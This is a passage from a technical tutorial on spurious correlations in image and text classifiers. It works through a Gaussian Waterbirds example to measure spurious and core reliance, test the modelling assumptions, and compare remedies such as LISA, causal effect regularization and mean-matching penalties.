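since the cross terms cancel (own calculation). Each term is a squared distance between means, measured against the noise within groups. The values in the running example are 4 and 9. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) describes its Gaussian model with a similar quantity, the difference between the squared strengths of the core and spurious features divided by their sum. That ratio runs from −1, where only the spurious feature carries a signal, to 1, where only the core feature does. It is −0.38 in the running example.

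Real training sets usually contain some minority examples. For that case Welfert and colleagues derive the ERM weights under squared loss. If the background agrees with the bird in a share $\rho$ of cases, and classes and backgrounds are balanced, their result is equivalent to

$$\beta\;\propto\;\big(\Sigma+\rho(1-\rho)\,\Delta_{\text{spur}}\Delta_{\text{spur}}^\top\big)^{-1}\big(\Delta_{\text{core}}+(2\rho-1)\,\Delta_{\text{spur}}\big).$$

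The vector on the right is the raw difference between the class averages, with the contamination by the background that the previous section described. The matrix on the left partly offsets it, because the minority examples show that the background varies within a class. In the running example this gives:

| Agreement $\rho$ | ERM weights | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (2, 0) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
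| 80% | (2, 0.74) | 7.3% | 33.8% |
| 95% | (2, 1.89) | 3.9% | 61.9% |
| 99% | (2, 2.70) | 3.6% | 72.9% |
| 100% | (2, 3) | 3.6% | 75.6% |

The extreme case is a good approximation at 99% agreement. At 95%, the level in Waterbirds, it overstates the minority error by about 14 points, and at 80% it is far off. The table also shows why ERM leads to such a high minority error. Relying on the background lowers the average error, which at 95% agreement is 6.8% for ERM and 15.9% for a head that ignores the background.

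### Overcorrection

A method that reduces spurious reliance can go past zero. Here are four heads for the running example, all with the threshold at $m$:

| Weights | $s$ | $c$ | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2.50 | 1.11 | 3.6% | 75.6% |
| (2, 1) | 1.34 | 1.79 | 5.9% | 41.2% |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| (2, −1) | −1.34 | 1.79 | 41.2% | 5.9% |

The last head, (2, −1), treats water as evidence for a landbird. It has the same worst-group error as (2, 1), but now the majority groups have the higher error. A user might still care a great deal which of the two heads they get. If 95% of the pictures follow the usual pattern, the average error is 7.6% for (2, 1) and 39.4% for (2, −1).

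A head trained only on the minority groups would go further and learn (2, −3). *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a model of this kind, with one core and one spurious feature. The cue agrees with the label in the model's easy examples but not in its hard ones. The best weights for the two sets of examples have opposite signs on the spurious feature, and each reaches the same low error on its own set. In the running example that error is 3.6%, compared with 15.9% for the best single head. The single head does worse because it must apply one linear rule to every group without knowing which group a picture belongs to.

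The two reliances cannot change independently. In the running example, a head whose weights make an angle $\theta$ with the bird coordinate has $c=2\cos\theta$ and $s=3\sin\theta$. If $s$ could be set to zero in the ERM head while $c$ stayed at 1.11, the worst-group error would fall from 75.6% to 29.0%. The rest of the improvement, down to 15.9%, comes from $c$ rising to 2 as weight moves from the background to the bird.

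Even a little reliance on the spurious direction raises the worst-group error. The weights (10, 1) point in almost the same direction as (1, 0), but they raise the minority error to 19.9% and lower the majority error to 12.6%. Because of the absolute value, the worst-group error rises in proportion to $|s|$ near zero, while $c$ changes only in proportion to $s^2$.

### LISA and correlated noise

The Gaussian setting comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. They propose LISA, a method that trains on blends of two examples, averaging both the inputs and the labels. The pair has either the same class and different domains, or the same domain and different classes. To explain why this helps, they model four Gaussian groups with a shared covariance and the same class difference in both domains. In the case where the minority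 groups are empty, they write the worst-group error as the larger of two values:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\tfrac12\tilde\Delta-\Delta_{\text{core}})^\top\beta}{\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\,\beta}}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\tfrac12\tilde\Delta^\top\beta}{\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\,\beta}}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Delta$ is the difference between the class averages. Park and colleagues replace $\tilde\Delta$ with $\Delta_{\text{core}}+\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ and obtain their theorem. They also use cross-entropy to find the ERM weights, where Yao and colleagues use squared loss.

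In this model, blending random pairs gives the same weights as ERM. Both forms of LISA replace the contaminated class difference with $\Delta_{\text{core}}$, and both would learn (1, 0) in the running example. Yao and colleagues prove that, given enough data, LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM under a condition that requires $\Delta_{\text{core}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ to be negative (own calculation). The condition isn't necessary, because LISA also has the lower error in the running example, which doesn't meet it.

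They call $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{core}}$ the direction of the "invariant prediction rule". It is the best direction for telling the classes apart within one domain, but it may not be a good one for a head with a single threshold. If the two coordinates of the running example have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and the means are unchanged, $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{core}}$ is proportional to (2, −1). Like the probe weights in the previous section, these weights cancel some of the shared noise, but they also subtract half of the background's shift. This gives $s=-1.73$ and $c=2.31$.

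| Weights | Where they come from | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | ERM, no minority examples | 6.3% | 86.2% |
| (2, −1) | $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{core}}$ | 38.6% | 2.2% |
| (3.5, −1) | LISA, same-class pairs | 26.1% | 5.5% |
| (6.5, −1) | Squared loss, four equal groups | 20.5% | 9.3% |
| (1, 0) | Orthogonal to $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The LISA row assumes mixing weights from a Beta(2, 2) distribution. The (2, −1) head would have an error of only 12.4% in every group if it used a separate threshold for each background, but that requires knowing the background of each new picture.

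Even with perfectly balanced groups, the fourth head relies negatively on the background. Welfert and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming $\Delta_{\text{spur}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{core}}=0$. Under this assumption, balancing the groups produces weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{core}}$, which have no spurious reliance. Whether the assumption holds depends on the noise as well as the means. In their simulated data, the spurious and core directions are 135 degrees apart, but the assumption holds because of the correlation in the noise.

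With the extra assumption, three remedies provably reach the same worst-group error, which is lower than ERM's. The remedies are discarding examples until the groups are equal in size, giving small groups more weight, and blending same-class pairs from different domains. Retraining the last layer of a network on CelebA gave a worst-group error of 56.7% with ERM and between 19.3% and 22.9% with the three remedies. This fits the predicted order, although the experiment used logistic regression with a strong penalty on the weights, and the theorem concerns squared loss.

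Zero spurious reliance is usually the best target for the worst group, but there are exceptions. The lowest worst-group error has $s=0$ exactly when

$$\big|\Delta_{\text{core}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{spur}}\big|\;\le\;\Delta_{\text{spur}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{spur}}$$

Removing reliance on a spurious cue can raise the worst-group error if the cue is weak and its noise correlates strongly with the core feature. By my own calculation, if the background shifted the mean by 1 instead of 3 and the correlation were 0.8, ERM would learn weights of (2, −1) on the core feature and the background, with 13.2% error on the majority groups and 3.1% on the minority groups. Forcing the background weight $s$ to zero would raise both to 15.9%.

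### Other theory

In the Gaussian model, ERM still relies on the background with more data or less regularisation, because the bird coordinate is a noisy sign of the class and the background adds information that lowers the average error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) instead studies a linear model where the spurious part of each input adds no information about the label once the core part is known. The paper measures reliance on the spurious part by replacing the core part with one from an unrelated example and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For example, if a truck replaces the boat in an image and the model still leans towards "boat", it is using the blue background.

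Without regularisation, this covariance is zero on average over the noise in the labels. Ridge regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights, makes it positive because spreading weight over two correlated features lowers the penalty. For example, if one core and one spurious coordinate each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the true weights are (1, 0), then the paper's formula with an effective penalty of 0.1 gives weights of about (0.73, 0.23) (own calculation). The paper also proves that at the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss, spurious reliance is positive and still increasing with the penalty. Someone who tunes the penalty on data like the training set will therefore choose a model that relies on the spurious feature.

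Which model fits better depends on how completely the embedding captures the class. The Gaussian model fits better when a frozen extractor leaves the bird partly ambiguous, and some intervention on the background is then necessary. If the core features make the class clear, weaker regularisation may be enough to remove much of the reliance on the background, at least when there are more examples than dimensions.

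Models with more parameters than examples behave differently because they can fit every training example. In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, Lai and Muthukumar (2024) analyse such a model with a spurious feature and find that the size of the importance weights controls a trade-off between worst-case robustness and average accuracy.

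In all of these models, a linear rule can detect the class. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) instead examines one where the class depends on the product of two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and a third coordinate serves as the cue. A predictor that uses only the cue is right on a share $1-\lambda$ of all cases, where $\lambda$ is the minority share, and wrong on every minority case. Both classes have the same mean on the first two coordinates, so the core direction in the raw input is zero, and no linear head on the raw input can have a worst-group error below 50% (own calculation). The data contain information about the class, but it contributes to $c$ only after a feature extractor turns it into a difference between means.

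### Measuring reliance in a trained head

Measuring $s$ and $c$ does not require the full covariance matrix, because $\beta^\top\Sigma\beta$ is the variance of the head's scores within groups. The measurement should again use held-out examples labelled by class and domain.

1. Compute the score $\beta^\top z+\beta_0$ for every held-out example. For a head with one weight vector per class, use the difference between the scores of two classes.
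2. Compute the mean and variance of the scores in each group. Average the four variances with equal weight and take the square root.
3. Divide the four mean scores by this standard deviation, and call the results $t(y,d)$.
4. Calculate

$$s=\tfrac12\big[t(+,W)-t(+,L)+t(-,W)-t(-,L)\big],$$

$$c=\tfrac12\big[t(+,W)-t(-,W)+t(+,L)-t(-,L)\big],$$

and the offset $b$, which is the plain average of the four values of $t$.

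5. Predict the error of each group as $\Phi\big(-\tfrac12c-\tfrac12\,y\,d\,s-y\,b\big)$, with $d=+1$ for water and $d=-1$ for land.
6. Compare each prediction with the share of mistakes that the head actually makes in that group.

The theorem of Park and colleagues assumes that the offset $b$ is zero. When $b$ is included, the worst-group error becomes $\Phi(\tfrac12|s|+|b|-\tfrac12c)$ (own calculation). The offset can matter a good deal when the classes are unbalanced. Suppose that the head in the running example uses only the bird, but that 23% of its training pictures show waterbirds, as in Waterbirds. ERM then moves the threshold in favour of landbirds, with $b\approx-0.60$. The error rises to 34.4% for waterbirds and falls to 5.5% for landbirds, on either background. Someone who looked only at worst-group accuracy might blame the background, although $s$ is zero.

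The variance in step 2 must be measured around each group's own mean. The SCER algorithm of Park and colleagues instead computes the covariance of all embeddings around their common mean, which also includes the differences between groups. For the ERM head in the running example, on held-out data with equal groups, that larger variance would give predictions of 14.3% and 65.9% instead of the correct 3.6% and 75.6%.

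All four groups must be present, because with only the two majority groups we can measure the sum $s+c$ but not $s$ and $c$ separately. The size of the rarest group also limits the precision of the comparison in step 6. If that group has 140 held-out examples and a true error of 20%, the observed error has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a 5-point gap between prediction and observation would be weak evidence against the model.

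Park and colleagues find that worst-group accuracy correlates negatively with their spurious term and positively with their core term. Comparing the predicted and observed errors in each group is a stricter test, because a correlation can have the right sign even if the formula gives the wrong numbers. Where the predicted and observed errors agree, $s$, $c$ and $b$ show whether a high error comes from the background, a weak core signal or a misplaced threshold. If they differ by more than chance would explain, this suggests that an assumption has failed, such as equal variances, Gaussian scores or a background effect that is the same across classes. Each assumption needs its own check.

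## Checking the assumptions on your own data

The error formula in the previous section fits a real classifier only if the group means and spreads of its embeddings have the geometry the derivation assumed. Labelled held-out embeddings are enough to detect failures of additivity, shared covariance and linear encoding. But a spurious direction that contains more than the cue can pass all of these checks, and detecting it takes extra information. The figures for the constructed examples below are our own calculations.

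### Additivity

Additivity claims that a change of background shifts the mean embedding by the same vector in both classes. Suppose that the means in the running example change to these, with unit variance as before:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | (−0.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| **Waterbird** | (0.5, −1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Going from land to water now moves waterbirds by (1, 3) and landbirds by (−1, 3). The average shift is still (0, 3), and the core direction is still (2, 0). The head (1, 0) therefore has $s=0$ and $c=2$, and the formula predicts an error of 15.9% in every group. But the true errors are 6.7% on water and 30.9% on land, because the classes are three units apart on water and one unit apart on land.

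The missing quantity is half the difference between the two background effects, which statisticians call an interaction:

$$\Delta_{\text{int}}=\tfrac12\Big(\big[\mu(+,W)-\mu(+,L)\big]-\big[\mu(-,W)-\mu(-,L)\big]\Big).$$

Here it is (1, 0). The symbol $i$ denotes $\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{int}}$ divided by the same within-group standard deviation as $s$ and $c$. Each group's error is then $\Phi(-\tfrac12c-\tfrac12yd\,s-\tfrac12d\,i-y\,b)$, and when the offset $b$ is zero, the worst-group error is $\Phi(\tfrac12|s|+\tfrac12|i|-\tfrac12c)$. A penalty on $s$ alone does not act on the $\tfrac12|i|$ term.

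For a given head, the test needs only the four scaled mean scores $t(y,d)$ from the previous section:

$$i=\tfrac12\big[t(+,W)-t(+,L)-t(-,W)+t(-,L)\big].$$

The Waterbirds validation set has roughly 140 waterbirds and 460 landbirds on each background, which gives $i$ a standard error of about 0.07.

A small $i$ supports the assumption for only one head, but a penalty or projection uses the whole vector, so the background differences of the two classes should also be compared in angle and length. In the altered example, both have length 3.2 and they are 37 degrees apart. The two core differences, (3, 0) on water and (1, 0) on land, point the same way but differ threefold in length. Both pairs should be checked because the same interaction can appear as a difference in angle in one pair and a difference in length in the other.

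Sampling error also rotates estimated directions, so a large angle alone is weak evidence against additivity. In the 2,048-dimensional version of the original example, where additivity holds exactly, the two background differences estimated from the Waterbirds training set would be about 73 degrees apart. A fairer test is to split every group into random halves, estimate $\Delta_{\text{int}}$ from each half, and take the inner product of the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so the expected inner product is $\|\Delta_{\text{int}}\|^2$, which is 0 under additivity and 1 in the altered example. For comparison, the same calculation for the spurious direction gives 9.

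The components have to keep their signs. The main definition of SCER takes absolute values, which turn both (1, 3) and (−1, 3) into (1, 3), so the two classes seem to agree perfectly. A head that doesn't rely on (1, 3), such as (3, −1), misclassifies half of the landbirds on land if its threshold stays at the average of the four means.

How to respond to a failure depends on the direction of the interaction. If $\Delta_{\text{int}}$ is nearly orthogonal to the head, the errors barely change and the average direction is good enough for measuring that head. If the background effects of the two classes are both large along the head but have opposite signs, they largely cancel in the average. Penalising or removing each class's direction separately accounts for both effects, but it can also suppress the class signal. In the altered example, the vectors (1, 3) and (−1, 3) span the whole plane,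 so removing both leaves nothing to classify with. A real embedding has many more dimensions, but the class signal can still be lost, because the span of the two directions always contains $\Delta_{\text{int}}$, which may be parallel to the core direction.

No other classifier on these embeddings would help either. The best possible rule for telling apart the two land groups, with means (0.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5), has an average error of 30.9%, so at least one of the groups must have an error that high. Separating the birds on land better requires changing the extractor, for example by training it on more pictures of them or giving more weight to the existing ones.

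### Shared covariance

The formula also uses the same spread for every group. Suppose that two groups have mean scores one unit from the decision boundary, on the correct side, but that the scores have a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. Their error rates are 15.9% and 30.9%, and comparing the group means would not reveal this difference. If half of the groups have one spread and half have the other, pooling the variances gives a standard deviation of 1.58 and a predicted error rate of 26.4% for every group.

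You can check whether the groups have equal variance by comparing the variances from step 2 of the measuring procedure before averaging them. A standard deviation estimated from 140 roughly Gaussian scores has a relative error of about 6%, so a twofold difference between groups is easy to see. If the groups differ, using each group's own standard deviation instead of the pooled one corrects the predictions.

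In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) directly compared the spread of groups using the top eigenvalue of each group's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the group varies most. They fine-tuned an image network on Waterbirds and CelebA and a language model on CivilComments and MultiNLI, balancing the classes. Within each class, the minority group's top eigenvalue was at least as large as the majority group's on all four datasets, apart from one training run on CelebA. The comparison holds only within a class, because a majority group in one class could have larger eigenvalues than a minority group in another. In most cases, the class with the largest ratio of top eigenvalues between its groups also had the largest accuracy gap between them.

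This is evidence against a shared covariance, though part of the effect may come from group size. In high dimensions, the top eigenvalue of a sample covariance overestimates the true one, especially when the sample is small. If 2,048 coordinates all had unit variance in both groups, the expected top eigenvalue would be about 50 for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 6 for the 1,057 on water. The bias is smaller in real embeddings because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. It is also less of a concern in the other three datasets, where even the smallest group has more than a thousand training examples. Anyone repeating the comparison should still subsample the larger group to match the smaller one. The head may also ignore the widest direction, in which case that direction has no effect on the errors, so the variance of the scores is the more relevant measurement.

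Unequal spread can affect accuracy even when no group is rare. *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra* (2024) found that the eigenvalues of the class covariances correlate with per-class performance even when the classes are equally large. The volume of a class, which depends on the product of its eigenvalues, predicted performance less well, so a single measure of spread can miss differences relevant to performance.

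Park and colleagues call the shared covariance "empirically well-grounded" and cite two lines of work. The first is *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures* (Seddik, Louart and colleagues, 2020). GANs are networks that generate images from Gaussian noise. Both the generator and the network that embeds its images consist of operations that stretch distances by a bounded factor, so the embeddings keep some of the regularity of the noise. Seddik and colleagues use this to prove that, as the number of examples and dimensions grows, the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between embeddings behave as if each class were Gaussian. They checked this with three networks on 1,500 images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers, and found that the eigenvalues matched the Gaussian prediction for real photographs too.

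The theorem supports the assumption of Gaussian distributions but not of a shared covariance, because each class in the model has its own mean and matrix of second moments, which the matching Gaussian mixture preserves. Park and colleagues nevertheless cite the work as support for a "dominant shared covariance structure across groups". The cited work's experiments also compare classes of images, so they provide little evidence about minority and majority groups within one class.

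### Neural collapse as a defence

The second line of work concerns neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, define it as a geometry that appears late in training. The embeddings of each class converge to a single point, the class centres move as far apart as possible at equal angles, and the head's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's centre. Park and colleagues argue from this that the within-class covariances become more similar during training.

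The covariances do approach one another, since all of them approach zero, but the error depends on the ratios of distance to standard deviation. If we shrink the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2 by a factor of a hundred, including the distances to the boundary, the two covariances become almost identical in absolute terms, but the errors are still 15.9% and 30.9%. If collapse were complete, every waterbird in the training set would have the same embedding, so the means on land and on water would coincide and the training data would contain no spurious direction to penalise.

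The benchmarks may not reach this state anyway. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, had suspected that collapse onto class means dominated by the majority groups explains why ordinary training produces biased heads. To test this they tracked

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{m}\operatorname{trace}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big),$$

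where $m$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the covariance of embeddings around their class means, $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the covariance of the class means, and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse. Collapse sends this quantity to zero. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, it fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The values on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

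Hill and colleagues seem to have measured the features before the network averages them over the image grid, which weakens the result. They list 100,352 features per image for a ResNet-50, which is 2,048 features at each of 49 grid positions, but the head receives only the 2,048 averages. Averaging removes variation between positions, so the vector that the head uses could be closer to collapse than their figures suggest.

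Group imbalance makes the defence even less certain. According to Li and colleagues, class imbalance distorts the standard geometry, and past a certain ratio the weight vectors of all the rare classes can merge into one. Rare groups within a class might behave differently. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) describes class imbalance as fundamentally different from spurious correlation, and calls a direct link between neural collapse and performance on new data an open problem. Collapse is also a property of the training set, whereas worst-group error depends on the spread of new examples. For now, LaBonte and colleagues' eigenvalue comparison is more relevant than either reference, and it is evidence against equal spread.

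If the test finds unequal spread, the remedy depends on which groups have the wider spread. Suppose all waterbirds have a standard deviation of 2 and all landbirds 1, with both means one unit from the boundary. Moving the boundary a third of a unit towards the landbirds equalises the errors at 25.2%. If only waterbirds on land have the wider spread, moving the boundary to help them raises the error on both landbird groups. GroupDRO responds to such a group because a wide spread raises its average loss, while a penalty on mean differences does not. Training a separate head on group-balanced data can also find a direction along which the wide group varies less.

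### Linear encoding

A penalty on mean differences can act on a cue only if the cue shifts the group means. The land backgrounds in Waterbirds are a mixture of bamboo and broadleaf forest. Suppose the two are equally common in each class, and the second coordinate of the embedding averages 2 for broadleaf forest, −2 for bamboo and 0 for water, with unit noise in each case. The first coordinate averages 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds.

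The second coordinate then averages zero in all four groups. The spurious direction is zero, every head has $s=0$, and a logistic regression trained to predict the background from the embedding learns only a constant. But a nonlinear rule that predicts "land" whenever the second coordinate is above 1 or below −1 is right for 84% of the pictures on land and 68% of those on water.

Even a linear head can have unequal errors here. The weights (1, 1) give an error of 24.0% on water and 38.9% on land, because forest and bamboo shift the score in opposite directions. The variance check detects part of the problem because the scores spread more on land. Using each group's own standard deviation predicts an error of 34.2% on land, and the remaining gap to 38.9% comes from the two humps in the distribution of scores.

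Ordinary training of a linear head is unlikely to produce those weights, because the second coordinate has no linear relation to the class in this example. But a head with a hidden layer can compute the coordinate's distance from zero and use it to detect the background, which in Waterbirds agrees with the class 95% of the time. Equal group means are therefore reassuring only for linear heads on that particular embedding. If someone later replaces the head with a deeper one or continues to train the extractor, the classifier can start relying on the background again.

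You can test for nonlinear encoding by training a logistic regression and a more flexible model, such as a small network with one hidden layer, to predict the domain from the embedding separately within each class. The comparison should use held-out pictures and weight the domains equally. If only the flexible model beats chance, the embedding contains the cue in a form that the mean difference misses. A histogram of the scores in each group often shows why. If the histogram has two humps, a finer domain label may restore a linear signal. In the example, forest minus water is (0, 2) and bamboo minus water is (0, −2), and both are ordinary spurious directions.

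### Purity

The last assumption is that the difference between domains contains only the cue. It can fail even when all the earlier checks pass. For example, in a collection of found photographs, the waterbirds on water might be ducks and those on land gulls, with ducks easier to recognise. The landbird species photographed on water might also look more like waterbirds than the forest species do. In this example, the first coordinate averages 1.5 for ducks, 0.5 for gulls, −0.5 for landbirds on water and −1.5 for landbirds on land. The background itself changes only the second coordinate, from −1.5 on land to 1.5 on water.

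The background difference is then (1, 3) in both classes. Additivity holds exactly and the covariances are equal, but the first entry comes from the species. A head with no reliance on this direction is (3, −1). It looks excellent on such photographs, and it fails when the same species turn up equally often on both backgrounds:

| Weights | Worst-group error, original photographs | Worst-group error, species equally common on both backgrounds |
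|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 17.1% | 33.6% |
| (1, 0) | 30.9% | 18.8% |

The first head subtracts part of the background coordinate to cancel the effect of the species, so moving the same bird from land to water lowers its "waterbird" score by almost one standard deviation. The penalty has replaced one spurious reliance with another. Held-out data from the same source cannot reveal this, because species and background are correlated there too.

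The direct test is to change the cue and keep everything else fixed. For pictures, one can cut out a bird, paste it onto several backgrounds and average the change in the embedding. For text, one can add or delete the word in question. In the example, the average paired change would be (0, 3), 18 degrees from the difference in group means. Where editing is impractical, one can use species labels to compute the difference in mean embedding between backgrounds within each species that occurs on both, then average over species. If the paired change differs from the difference in group means by more than sampling error, the paired change is the better spurious direction, provided that the editing leaves no visible traces.

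### When the cue is a legitimate predictor

Even a pure direction sometimes should not be penalized, because forcing $s$ to zero would remove meaning along with bias. In MultiNLI, for example, writers overused negation words in contradictions, but "not" can turn an entailment into a contradiction, so a classifier that ignored it would misread sentences. Similarly, mentioning a religion does not make an online comment toxic, but it may show whom an insult is aimed at.

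Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, propose to estimate how much an attribute affects the label before deciding how strongly the classifier may respond to it. Their method, AutoACER, has two stages. The first estimates the causal effect $\mathrm{TE}_a$ of each attribute $a$, which is the change in the expected label if someone set the attribute from 0 to 1. The second trains the classifier $f$ with the usual loss plus the penalty

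$$R\sum_a \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x_{a})-f(x_{a'})-\mathrm{TE}_a\big)^2\Big],$$

where $x_a$ and $x_{a'}$ are versions of the same input with different values of the attribute and $R$ sets the strength. For an attribute with no effect, the penalty asks for identical outputs. For one with a real effect, it asks for a response of the estimated size.

Observational data do not always determine the effect. Kumar and colleagues prove that they can recover it in two settings. In the first, the label depends on the attribute only through the observed input, as when human raters read a comment and nothing else. Then

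$$P(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_x P(Y\mid x)\,P(x\mid \mathrm{do}(a)),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means setting the attribute by intervention. This requires a way to generate inputs with the attribute changed. In the second setting, every attribute that causes the label is among those observed, and ordinary data are enough. If an unobserved attribute also influences the label, the effect may not be identifiable.

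The first formula requires $P(Y\mid x)$ for edited inputs, and estimates from a model trained on the original data may reflect the same spurious correlation. Asking people to label the edited inputs avoids this problem. With 300 pairs and a yes-or-no label, the standard error of the average effect is at most 0.06 (own calculation), which is small enough to distinguish a strong effect from none.

Rough effect estimates may still be useful. In a simplified linear model, Kumar and colleagues penalise the weights of each attribute by $1/|\mathrm{TE}_a|$ and prove that only the ranking of the estimates has to be right. Suppose a causal attribute has an estimated effect of 0.4, and a spurious attribute has an estimated effect of 0.1 but a true effect of zero. The penalties are 2.5 and 10, so the spurious attribute is penalised more (own calculation). A method that sorts attributes into spurious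 and causal with a cut-off at 0.05 would have classified both as causal. But the proof assumes that each coordinate of the embedding belongs to only one kind of attribute, which is a form of purity.

Experiments tested the method on synthetic text with an unobserved confounder, handwritten digits with noisy labels, and tweets in which race correlates with sentiment. In the reported results, classifiers trained with the method depended less on the spurious attribute than those trained with earlier methods, at similar or better accuracy, and the advantage was greatest when the spurious correlation was high. The effect is also hardest to estimate when the correlation is high, because few examples show the attribute without its usual label.

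The natural way to adapt a penalty based on mean differences is to pull $s$ towards a target other than zero, chosen according to how strongly the classifier should respond to the cue. A causal estimate alone is not enough to set that target. The background has no causal effect on a bird's species, but if the two will stay correlated wherever the classifier is used, as for the bird app in the first section, an estimated effect of zero is not a sufficient reason to remove the cue.

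## Penalties: matching group means and penalising gradients

A classifier can stop relying on the spurious direction if its head's weights become orthogonal to that direction, or if its feature extractor changes until the direction shrinks to zero. In the running example, changing the head takes its weights from (2, 3) to (1, 0) and leaves the group means where they are. Changing the feature extractor makes the means on land and on water coincide, so $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ goes from (0, 3) to (0, 0) and every linear head has $s=0$.

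The choice matters if someone later reuses the embeddings. If only the head was changed, the embeddings still contain the background, and a new head trained in the ordinary way would learn (2, 3) again. Changing the features prevents this, but it requires training the extractor, which can damage features that are also needed to predict the class.

If the whole network is trainable, a penalty on $(\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{spur}})^2$ changes both the head weights $\beta$ and the spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ in the features. Its gradient with respect to $\beta$ is $2(\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{spur}})\,\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, so gradient descent reduces the part of $\beta$ that lies along $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. Its gradient with respect to $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ is $2(\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{spur}})\,\beta$, so descent shrinks only the part of $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ that lies along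 the current $\beta$. SCER, which adds a multiple of spurious reliance to its loss, also changes both. Mean matching mainly changes the features, while gradient penalties mainly change the layers above a frozen extractor.

### Matching means

The simplest feature penalty is the squared distance between the domain means of each class, added over the classes:

$$\sum_y\big\|\mu(y,W)-\mu(y,L)\big\|^2 = 2\,\|\Delta_{\text{spur}}\|^2+2\,\|\Delta_{\text{int}}\|^2.$$

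The equality holds because the background differences of the two classes are $\Delta_{\text{spur}}+\Delta_{\text{int}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{spur}}-\Delta_{\text{int}}$. This penalty therefore also acts on the interaction.

It is a special case of *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$. MMD is the largest difference in average value between $P$ and $Q$ that any function from a chosen set can produce. If the set contains the linear functions $w^\top z$ with $\|w\|\le1$, the largest difference is $\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|$, which the function reaches when $w$ points from one mean to the other. More flexible sets come from a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two embeddings are:

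$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')+\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,u),$$

where $z,z'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $u,u'$ are independent draws from $Q$. With the linear kernel $k(a,b)=a^\top b$, independence gives $\mathbb{E}[z^\top z']=\mu_P^\top\mu_P$, and the three terms add up to

$$\mu_P^\top\mu_P+\mu_Q^\top\mu_Q-2\,\mu_P^\top\mu_Q=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2.$$

The MMD with a Gaussian kernel also detects differences that leave the mean unchanged, because it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the earlier example where bamboo and broadleaf forest shift the embedding in opposite directions, the linear MMD between land and water is zero. With the kernel $\exp(-(a-b)^2/2)$ on the background coordinate, the squared MMD is 0.29, compared with 0.90 for the background in the running example (own calculation).

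Neither version directly measures reliance. If the extractor multiplies the background coordinate by 0.1, the squared distance between the means falls from 9 to 0.09, but the noise shrinks too. ERM can then multiply the weight on that coordinate by ten, leaving the worst-group error at 75.6%. Spurious reliance does not have this weakness, because its numerator and denominator shrink together.

Small batches also inflate the estimated distance between group means. With 27 examples per group and 2,048 coordinates of unit variance, the squared distance between two sample means is too large by 152 on average, while the true value in the running example is 9 (own calculation). Training could then lower the penalty mostly by shrinking the overall spread of the embeddings. Excluding each example's inner product with itself from the estimate removes this bias, but not the noise.

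### Whether to match within classes

Some methods match whole domains and ignore the class. They therefore penalise the raw domain difference, which includes a component along the core direction. In the running example at 95% agreement, this difference is (1.8, 3). The core component would remain after training had removed the background effect, so the penalty would keep discouraging the classifier from using the core direction.

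Matching the average scores of the two domains can be just as harmful. For fixed features, a head that gives land and water the same average score must have weights orthogonal to (1.8, 3), and so proportional to (5, −3). Its error is 46.6% on the majority groups and 5.2% on the minority groups. Far more waterbirds than landbirds are on water, so the only way to equalise the averages is to lower a bird's score for being on water.

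Even so, matching within classes is not always right. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) seek a classifier whose prediction would stay the same if only the cue changed. They show that the statistical independence such a classifier must satisfy depends on how the data arose.

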